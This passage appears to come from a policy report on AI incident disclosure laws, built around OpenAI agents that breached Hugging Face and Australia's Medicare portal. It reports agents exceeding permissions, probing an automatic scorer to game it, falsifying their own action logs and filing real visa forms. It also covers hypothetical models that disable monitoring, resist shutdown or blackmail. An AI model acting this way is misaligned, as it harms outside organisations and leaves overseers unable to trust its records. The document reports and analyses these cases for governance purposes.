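- Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced it to the same kind of test, and on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop it.
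- On 5 July responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, made some fixes and resumed the tests on 7 July.

The break-in began four days later. OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response. American reactor operators already have a duty to report near misses. A similar duty for AI developers could have started a reporting deadline running on 27 June, two weeks before Hugging Face was attacked.

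### How OpenAI's account changed

In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) described the test environment as "highly isolated" and said its own security team had discovered the activity. It did not mention the earlier alarms. It attributed the attack to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, and "an even more capable pre-release model". A week later it corrected its description of the second model, calling it a research prototype that it had never meant to release.

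The same update said that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face. The August report is consistent with this but adds that on 19 July a different internal model, from the same family as OpenAI's forthcoming Astra, regained administrator access inside OpenAI's own systems. Readers who had inferred from the July update that no model related to Astra had acted without authorisation would have been wrong.

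The explanation of the agents' behaviour changed too. OpenAI first said that they broke in to get the answers to their test. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, examined the agents' records and published their findings on the same day as the technical report. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the automatic scorer worked. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, but they wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them, so they looked for ways to fool it.

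About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files to one another, and about 700 joined the attack. Some also experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions. The investigators found altered entries in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts, all of them small tests. Falsifying records is more worrying than looking up answers, because developers rely on those records to find out what an agent did.

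Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* argues that OpenAI's corrections are not evidence of bad reporting, because OpenAI dated them and did not change its claims silently. This defence holds for things OpenAI learned later, but it is weaker for the alarms of June and July, which OpenAI's own responders had handled at the time. Their omission left the public uninformed whatever the cause, which may have been poor internal communication rather than a wish to hide anything. According to the technical report, the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of the agents' messages.

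### What the outside investigators could see

Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 unredacted transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and a copy of the main message board. They also spoke to nine researchers in some depth. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

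OpenAI set the limits of the investigation and chose the period it covered, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the events of May and the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. The parties agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had asked to add. The scope excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how it had handled the incident and whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. The investigators could not query the model mainly responsible, which OpenAI said it had also locked away from its own researchers.

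OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, except for a general description of the terms. Wijk and colleagues said that, apart from the redactions they marked, nothing important to their conclusions was missing. They also acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction.

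The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to give much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They did not catch the model lying, but could not rule out that it had.

The investigators originally planned to make a single two-day visit and use about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. OpenAI twice invited them back and eventually supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts chosen by a simpler, broader search, and they revised their report substantially each time. OpenAI deserves credit for that, but the investigators got the better evidence because the company they were investigating chose to provide it.

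A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* wanted OpenAI to give investigators the same access and editorial independence as the NTSB, the federal board that investigates air crashes. The commenter thought legislation should compel companies to do this after sufficiently serious incidents if they would not agree to it. METR had called in July for companies to log such incidents systematically and open the worst to independent investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

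### The Medicare portal

OpenAI took much longer to tell the Australian government about an incident in June. An internal agent was researching public spending on medicine when it got past the blocks on a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and reached non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the aftermath using almost 100 pages of emails and texts, which a minister tabled in parliament on 23 November at a senator's request. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of its agents' past activity. On 10 September it emailed a public address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, uses for security tip-offs. That was 84 days after the incident and at least 29 days after the team recorded it.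 OpenAI attributed the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

The government was slow as well. Staff first saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, told the country's signals intelligence agency and took the portal offline. The Prime Minister's office and the AI Safety Institute did not learn of the breach until 19 September. Services Australia's head of cybersecurity wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree that neither the company nor the agency would publish anything about the breach without the other's consent.

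Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it in New York on 23 September. The government therefore accounts for 13 of the 97 days the public waited. Some secrecy was reasonable while an attacker could still use the same weakness, but the portal had been offline since 15 September.

OpenAI published six other incident reports on 16 September, together with a framework for deciding when to release them. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* explains that cases affecting third parties go on a "Slow Track", which would explain why the Medicare case was not among the six. A slow track makes sense for publishing a report, but it doesn't explain why the victim should wait to be told.

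Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, but had learned that it is better "to inform even with partial information", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Nuclear reactor operators already have to report before they have all the facts.

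Kwon also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email.

### Anthropic, Meta and Google

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. Its head of safeguards, Dave Orr, later told the Australian committee that the Hugging Face attack had led Anthropic to review "hundreds of millions of transcripts", according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Anthropic had found no breaches of Australian government sites. One company's disclosure thus led a competitor to check its own records, which a confidential report to an agency might not have done.

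Meta made its disclosure on 5 August, and Google confirmed in September that it had had an incident in May.

Anthropic announced more cases in October. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that was supposed to complete a practice copy of an American visa form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete applications across May and August, and the State Department processed none of them. Anthropic itself reported the filings to the government.

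Another model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the department in early October, and the police criticised the delay. Nearly all of the delay came before Anthropic noticed, so a disclosure deadline that starts at discovery would have made little difference. It could even give companies a reason not to look. To shorten this kind of delay, a law would have to require developers to monitor what their agents do.

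### How open the companies were

The companies were arguably unusually open. OpenAI published a 37-page report that included warnings the company had missed, and by October it had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents. Anthropic reported its model's visa applications to the government without being asked. No legal duty appears in these accounts as a developer's reason for coming forward, although California already had a deadline for reporting the most serious incidents to the state.

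The timing reflects less well on OpenAI. It told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, but by then Hugging Face had announced the attack and found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. Hugging Face would probably have identified OpenAI soon anyway. In the Medicare case, where only OpenAI knew, the victim waited at least four weeks to be told. The cases also differ in seriousness, and OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review covering billions of agent runs, so two examples can't prove that the company moves faster when it is about to be found out. They do show how much a victim's chance of prompt notice depended on its own investigation.

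OpenAI's behaviour improved after Albanese criticised it in public. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI had notified New South Wales of a further breach within 48 hours. This looks like accountability working, but it took pressure from a prime minister. A small business whose server an agent had misused would not have had that influence.

The table also includes only incidents that somebody detected and disclosed. METR had documented dozens more across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. The companies were candid about many of the incidents they chose to describe, but outsiders generally learned of them late and had little way of knowing what was missing.

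### Inquiries and proposed laws

Australia set up a taskforce to look for gaps in the law and to decide whether OpenAI had committed an offence. Government sources at first thought an offence unlikely, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*. Ministers were also considering mandatory reporting, which OpenAI said it would welcome. By late November the government was planning to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

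Axios reported in September that US Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. On 30 September an official of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed to Reuters that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported that this investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed the breach, so the breach can't have prompted it.

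In October the White House's AI task force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon official in the dispute with Anthropic, to design the process. Three federal agencies then published voluntary guidance. According to Hoefer's summary, the guidance covers near misses as well as control incidents, which it defines as those in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, whether or not anyone outside is affected. Hoefer warns that a candid report would help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as an engineer.

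Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) on 25 June, about two weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. The Commerce Department would decide which models are powerful enough to be covered. According to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, developers would have seven days from discovery to report events such as a model evading human oversight or having its weights stolen. They could file a partial report and complete it later. For the most serious incidents, Commerce would have to tell congressional leaders within 48 hours.

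According to PolicyRisk's *AI Incident Reporting Act*, the bill would set a penalty of up to $2 million per violation, with each further day counted as a separate violation. It would also keep the reports confidential, so they would inform the government but not the public. In July, LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) listed the bill as referred to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, with Moran as its only sponsor.

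OpenAI asked Congress to make incident reporting mandatory on 9 September. It emailed Services Australia the same day, California time. The FRONTIER Act, a wider bill introduced in July, also includes incident reports. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September Representative Jay Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a possible floor vote in December.

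The definition of discovery matters more to Moran's seven-day reporting deadline than the number of days. If the seven days had started on 20 July, the deadline would have changed little at Hugging Face, because OpenAI made the incident public the next day. If the alarm of 27 June had counted as discovery, the report would have been due on 4 July, a week before the attack.

If the model was covered and entering a statistics portal counted as a reportable event, OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare breach by 19 August at the latest, 22 days before its email. But it would have owed that report to the Commerce Department in Washington, not to Services Australia.

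## Disclosure laws for frontier AI in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union

Congress was still debating such proposals in late 2026, but three states and the European Union had already passed laws requiring frontier developers to disclose information about their models. The first state law was the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Newsom had vetoed the stricter SB 1047 a year earlier and then convened a group of experts to propose an alternative. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), in its analysis of SB 53, called the new approach "very light-touch". The law does not let any official stop a developer from training or releasing a model.

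New York enacted the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, on condition that the legislature amend it. The original bill allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (2026), cut these to $1 million and $3 million and copied most of California's text. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment in March 2026.

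Illinois followed in July with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), the first state law to make large AI developers hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

### What the three state laws require

All three laws address catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition applies only if the model contributes by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

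The laws also share a definition of a critical safety incident, which covers four kinds of event:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and a person dies or suffers injury as a result.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or suffers injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception do not count.

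Under this definition, the theft of a frontier model's weights is reportable only if someone is hurt as a result. Deception by a model is the only incident on the list that is reportable before any harm occurs. An agent that entered an outside database without deceiving its own developer, as OpenAI's agent apparently did at Australia's Medicare portal, would probably fall outside all three laws.

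| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Same | Same |
| "Large" developers | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Same | Same |
| What large developers publish | A safety framework, and a report on each new model by the time of release | Same | Same, plus a summary of each audit and a redacted copy |
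| What officials receive in confidence | Incident reports; summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | Same | Same |
| Reportable incidents | The four kinds above | Same | Same |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that one occurred; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | Same as New York |
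| Who receives the incident report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Whistleblower clause | Protects safety staff; large developers need an anonymous internal channel | None | Same as California |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
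| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |

Developers below the revenue threshold must still report incidents and publish basic facts about each model, such as its release date and intended uses. But the main penalty clauses cover only large developers, so a smaller company that hid an incident would face no fine under them.

New York and Illinois also require large developers to file a statement identifying the company and its main owners. A developer may not operate a frontier model in either state without one, and the penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. Each state will publish a list of the companies that have filed.

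The laws address hidden models mainly through the internal-use summaries, but the requirement is weakly worded. A developer must send officials a summary of "any assessment" it makes of catastrophic risk from using a model internally. Its framework must describe how it assesses that risk, but the laws do not specify how often or how thoroughly it must do so. In California the developer can also replace the three-month schedule with another "reasonable" one it chooses, while in New York and Illinois officials must agree to the change.

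For a released model, California officials have a right to little more information than the developer publishes on its website. The state receives no full test results and has no equivalent of the inspectors at nuclear plants. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government. Californians would therefore learn very little from it about military use of a model.

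The whistleblower clauses in California and Illinois protect employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a specific and substantial danger, or a breach of the law, to managers or to state or federal officials. In California, if an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The clauses give less protection to engineers outside the safety teams, and neither protects employees who go to a newspaper.

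California and Illinois both prevent cities from setting their own rules on catastrophic risks from frontier developers' AI. Cambridge's council could impose its own rules on recombinant DNA laboratories in 1977, but San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, cannot do the same for these risks.

### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the EU threshold or learning that it will.

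Every developer that puts a general-purpose model on the European market must publish a summary of its training data and keep technical documentation that the European Commission's AI Office can demand to see. The developer of a model with systemic risk must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents without undue delay. These duties began in August 2025. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

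A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how a developer can comply. Developers who sign its safety chapter give the AI Office their complete safety framework. They also send it a report on each model, normally before release, with test results and their reasons for judging the remaining risk acceptable. That report is close to a safety case, and none of the American states requires one. The public may see much less, because signatories publish summaries of these documents only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

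The code sets deadlines for the first report of an incident according to the kind of harm:

- two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

European officials would therefore hear about stolen weights even if nobody had been injured. But the scope of the reporting duty is uncertain, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. The Act defines a serious incident by the harms an AI system causes in use, and its duties apply to models on the European market. A developer could argue that neither condition covers an agent running inside its own offices in California.

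OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a library of shared code, and it has not said whether it told the AI Office about the Medicare breach. The Institute for Law & AI thinks this legal uncertainty may be part of the reason. The institute wants regulators to interpret the duty according to its purpose and to give companies stronger reasons to report voluntarily.

### A worked example

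Suppose a company called Larkfield had revenue of $600 million in 2027 and has trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. It has not released the model, but staff at its offices in California, New York and Illinois use it to write code for a successor.

On the morning of Monday 6 March 2028, engineers find that the model has been switching off the software that monitors it and writing false entries in the logs to hide this. It has also gained access to computers it was not supposed to use. Nobody has been hurt. Larkfield concludes that the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, so the event is a critical safety incident. It must then do the following:

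1. By the morning of Thursday 9 March, it reports to New York's Department of Financial Services, and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and attorney general.
2. By Tuesday 21 March, it reports to California's Office of Emergency Services.
3. At its next quarterly filing, it sends all three states a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from using the model internally.

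The incident reports can be short, but they must give the date, a plain description and the reason the event qualifies. Larkfield may amend them later, but the laws, unlike the nuclear rules, do not require updates as the investigation proceeds. If the model had reached a hospital's equipment and put patients in immediate danger, Larkfield would have had to alert the police or another suitable authority by Tuesday 7 March.

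The public would see nothing that week, because all three states exempt the incident reports from their public records laws. At the start of 2029, each state must send its legislators and governor an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, with the details combined and the companies' names removed.

A reader might get a hint of the incident earlier. If Larkfield materially changes its framework in response, it must publish the new version within 30 days and justify the change. Its Illinois auditor could also examine how it handled the incident. Larkfield would have to publish the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it, but could redact the relevant passage.

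The result depends heavily on Larkfield's own judgement in March. If it decides that the false logs were a harmless quirk, it may conclude that the event does not qualify and report nothing. Regulators would then need a whistleblower to tell them. New York and Illinois leave less room for such judgements because their 72-hour deadline runs from the moment the company knows enough facts to support a reasonable belief that a qualifying event has occurred. If an engineer noticed the false entries on 1 March, the company's 72 hours might have started then.

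If Larkfield's revenue were $400 million, it would have to file the same incident reports but would not need a framework, quarterly summaries or an audit. In Europe it might not have to disclose anything, because the model is not on the market and none of the listed harms has clearly occurred.

### Compliance so far

Only California's law, SB 53, was in force in 2026, and much of what companies do under it is invisible to outsiders. Anyone can check whether a developer has published a framework. But SB 53 itself records that the major developers already did this voluntarily, so a published framework is weak evidence that the law has changed anything. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of state, European and voluntary rules, found that the state bills that became law were modest and mirrored industry practice, while the most demanding bills failed.

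The public cannot yet tell how many critical safety incidents developers have reported to California, whose first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027. The summary will count the reports the state received, but outsiders would also need to know how many incidents occurred to tell how many went unreported.

The fullest study of SB 53 is *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), which the Carnegie Endowment published in November. It argues that governments face a dilemma, because regulating AI too early may lock in bad rules and waiting leaves people exposed. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. The state trusts companies to design their own precautions and disclose what they find, and officials check the claims.

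The statute clearly relies on trust in developers but provides few ways to check on them. The Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports, and the attorney general can sue. Singer and colleagues say that California still needs to strengthen model evaluation and make sure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They also consider it unsettled which companies the law should cover and how detailed a framework must be. Nearly a year after the law took effect, there is no settled standard for judging whether a developer's published framework is too vague.

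One of the report's writers now works at Anthropic and another at California's Office of Emergency Services, while Dean Ball, who advised the project, has since joined OpenAI. These moves don't discredit their work, much of which they finished beforehand, but they suggest how few people have the expertise Illinois will need when it asks every large developer to find an independent auditor.

### Self-written standards and redactions

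The most common complaint about these laws is that companies write their own rules. A developer chooses the thresholds at which it will treat a model as dangerous and the precautions it will then take. The states can penalise a developer for breaking its own framework, so it has a reason to promise as little as possible. By contrast, a nuclear regulator must approve the technical specifications in a reactor operator's licence.

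However, these laws make a published promise enforceable. Before 2026 a developer could quietly ignore its own framework. It now risks a penalty for doing so and must publish a reason for any material change. New York requires somewhat more than California, since a framework there must describe the developer's methods "in detail" and the new office can add reporting requirements by regulation. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois audit as a move from transparency to verification, because the state no longer relies only on documents that developers write about themselves.

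The audit answers only part of the complaint, because the auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, including by following its own framework, but does not have to assess whether that framework is adequate. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, though neither may have a financial interest in the other and the payment cannot depend on the result. ARI's federal scheme would fix both weaknesses by setting national standards for the frameworks and eventually having the government assign the auditors. A bill before the New York State Senate would add third-party verification to the RAISE Act.

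*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025), written before Ball joined OpenAI, proposes a different remedy. Private bodies, authorised and overseen by government, would certify developers that volunteer. In return, certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. This would provide a standard that the developers had not written themselves. But it would also reduce the damages that encourage developers to take care, so the public would depend heavily on the certifier's competence.

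Redactions could remove much of the information the laws require developers to disclose. A developer may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of material it has removed and why, and keep the original for five years. No official has to approve the redaction, whereas the chemical right-to-know law makes a company justify its trade-secret claims to the government.

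The states' rule can be defended on the grounds that a court might later order the company to produce the original, which should discourage the most blatant abuse. In Illinois the auditor can see unredacted documents at once, although the developer may forbid note-taking and insist that the auditor read them on its premises. Yet the law directs the developer to send the state only the redacted version of the auditor's report. The law therefore lets a private firm learn more about a dangerous model than the state's own emergency managers do. Giving officials the full report in confidence would do developers little harm, since the Act already exempts unredacted audit reports from public records requests.

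### The free-speech objection

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court gave states some latitude to require advertisers to include "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about their services. Requiring a company to publish opinions on a disputed subject is much harder to justify.

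Two decisions of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, show how the objection might succeed. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the court ruled against a state law that made social media companies report how they defined and dealt with categories such as hate speech and disinformation. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), it ruled against a requirement that online businesses assess the risk of exposing children to harmful material. Those assessments were confidential, so keeping a report from the public does not by itself remove the constitutional problem.

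A developer that regards AI catastrophe as science fiction could argue that SB 53 makes it discuss a controversial theory on its own website. The best answer is that SB 53 concerns deaths, injuries and property damage, whereas the social media laws concerned lawful speech that some people found offensive. SB 53 also does not require a developer to reach a particular conclusion about the danger, and it excuses false statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

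SB 53's framework requirement is more vulnerable to legal challenge than its incident-reporting requirement because a framework contains judgements about future risk. An incident report states that something happened on a certain date, much as a reactor operator's report does. If a court struck down the framework requirement, the incident-reporting requirement could survive because SB 53 has a severability clause.

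### Conflicting state rules and federal pre-emption

The Free State Foundation (2026), a think tank that wants a light national framework, warned in March that an AI company could theoretically face 51 different laws on the same activity, each with its own definitions and deadlines. It thought start-ups would suffer most.

For frontier developers this has not happened. New York and California require identical frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds the same core template in all three states. The revenue threshold also spares start-ups from most of the duties. The Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus* looks at state AI laws more broadly and likewise concludes that those passed between 2023 and 2025 reflect a growing consensus.

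The law firm Wiley, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), stresses the gap between New York's 72-hour reporting deadline and California's 15-day one. The different deadlines add work, but a company can meet both by reporting to both states within 72 hours. The state laws do not conflict, because none of them requires anything that another prohibits.

Pre-emption means that Congress overrides state laws with a national one. The first serious attempt to pre-empt state AI laws failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a limit on state AI regulation from a larger bill, as DC Journal's *AI Regulatory Governance in 2026* recounts. House Republicans considered attaching a similar ban to the annual defence bill that autumn but dropped the idea. President Trump then issued an executive order against state AI laws that relied on Justice Department lawsuits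 and on withholding federal broadband money. Such an order can pressure states but cannot repeal their laws.

In 2026 the debate moved towards replacing the state disclosure laws with a federal one, as the Obernolte and Trahan draft, the Great American AI Act, would do. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considers the draft's frontier provisions the best federal framework proposed so far, but thinks the bill as written would do more harm than good because it pre-empts state law so broadly.

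OpenAI had published its own plan on 2 June, proposing a "reverse federalism" in which Congress would write recent and pending state laws into federal law (Khan, 2026, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation, accepts pre-emption of state law only if the federal law is strong, and only for the functions that Congress has taken over.

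In November, SB 53 was still in force, and Singer and colleagues were citing it as evidence for a federal policy that had not yet been settled. Developers therefore had to plan for the New York and Illinois laws to take effect on 1 January 2027.

The state laws already contain a narrower way to avoid duplicate reports. Each lets the state accept federal incident reporting in place of its own if the federal standard is at least roughly as strict. Illinois also requires equivalent audits, and New York still requires a copy of each report. The federal standard can be a guidance document. If California accepted such a document, a developer that chose to follow it would violate state law by failing to meet its terms. Congress could use the same test in a pre-emption clause, so that a federal rule would replace a state rule only if it gave officials at least as much information.

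### What Anthropic told investors

A company that sells shares to the American public must first give investors a prospectus describing its business and the main risks to it. Reuters reviewed a draft of Anthropic's prospectus before publication, and an opinion essay in Common Dreams relays the Reuters account. The draft warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that Anthropic's own models might resist shutdown, conceal or manipulate information, or behave in ways "resembling blackmail".

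Companies have some reason to take these warnings seriously, because investors can sue over a misleading prospectus. But the legal test is whether a reasonable investor would consider a fact important in deciding whether to buy. A danger to the public matters under that test only to the extent that it might affect the company through lawsuits, lost customers or new regulation. Anthropic was seeking a valuation near $2 trillion, according to the essay, so an accident that injured a dozen people might have too little financial effect to matter to its shareholders.

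Companies also have a reason to make risk warnings as broad as possible, since shareholders who were warned that almost anything could go wrong will find it hard to sue. A warning that models may resist shutdown protects Anthropic whether this has happened often or never. But it leaves out details a regulator would want, including which model might do so, how severe the behaviour was in tests and what Anthropic has done about it.

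The remedies differ too. An investor who dislikes the warning can refuse to buy the shares, and one who was misled can recover money. People who never bought a share have neither option. SB 53, by contrast, excludes a fall in the value of shares from the property damage that counts towards a catastrophe.

The Common Dreams essay argued that Congress should postpone the offering until it had established licences, independent safety tests, liability and compensation funds for frontier AI. Its central claim was that no company should announce a risk of catastrophe and sell shares to the public while no authority can evaluate the risk or stop deployment. The same rule would apply to OpenAI and other developers, and those already listed would need licences for their frontier work. The essay cited laws that required official approval before railways and electric utilities could issue securities.

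Its best argument was that a stock market listing would make a pause harder. Anthropic had reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade, and could not cancel about 80 percent of it. Shareholders expecting quarterly growth would resist a pause that left those computers idle, and once pension funds held the shares, millions of households would have a financial reason to oppose it too.

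But Anthropic had signed those contracts while it was still private, and its private investors also wanted growth. Postponing the share sale would have left the contracts in place and delayed the disclosures required of a listed company, which at least let outsiders see how much money depends on the next model. The case for requiring a licence before deployment is much stronger than the case for tying that licence to a share sale, because a developer that stayed private could be just as dangerous.

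The listing went ahead in November, according to the newspaper Adevărul. The essay had also made a smaller proposal that needed no new law. The Securities and Exchange Commission can delay an offering, but it cannot block one on the grounds that the business is dangerous. The essay called for the commission to delay Anthropic's offering until the company disclosed who would pay for the catastrophes it described, what insurance existed, and whether its computing contracts would allow a pause for safety without penalty. Investors could use the contract terms to estimate what a pause would cost them, and regulators could use them to judge whether the company was likely to pause.

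## Federal review of models before release in the United States

None of the three state laws gives officials access to a frontier model before its release. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, created a federal scheme under which developers can let the government test a model early. But the public does not know exactly which models qualify or how officials judge them, and has no right to learn the results.

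### What the order provides

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), bases the review on a model's cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software weaknesses. A model that could help to design a biological virus but was poor at hacking would fall outside it. The order gave several departments 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring these capabilities and to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, decides which models are covered.

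Under a voluntary framework, developers can then do three things:

- ask whether a model still in development is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners"
- work with officials to choose those partners, which get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure

Under the order, the 30 days come before a model's release to partners, though news reports often describe them as coming before its public release. A developer that planned to release a model to partners on 1 September and to the public on 1 October could give officials access from 2 August.

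Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out using this scheme to create a compulsory licence. The order sets no consequence for an unfavourable assessment. Officials can share their assessment with the developer and help choose the partners, but the order gives them no power to delay or block a release. It does not change any powers they have under other laws.

Nobody can enforce the order in court. It does not require publication of the results or a report to Congress, though even the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 required such reports.

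The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the review could miss dangerous models if major developers declined to take part, officials defined covered models too narrowly, or 30 days was too short to find the risks. It also noted that Anthropic and OpenAI already had agreements giving a civilian agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, access to major new models before and after release. Those agreements did not provide for public transparency either. Confidential testing therefore existed before the order, but the order let an intelligence agency decide which models were covered.

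### The Anthropic shutdown and the GPT-5.6 release

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the administration used export controls instead to restrict access to Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive barred access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. To ensure it complied, Anthropic switched both models off for every customer. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the directive unprecedented and reported that a US official had confirmed that the Commerce Department sent it.

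Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern. It understood the concern to be a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Officials had verbally described one that essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix the flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration, which it said had uncovered only a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities that other companies' models could find without a jailbreak.

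This account comes from a company that wanted to resume selling its product. The letter did not give the government's reasons, and the government may have known of a more serious problem. The Commerce Department ended the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert. Customers had lost a service for 18 days, and they had no published standard for judging whether the shutdown was justified.

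Anthropic also told the public about the directive on the day it arrived. The company supports the government having the power to block unsafe models, but said it should do so through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

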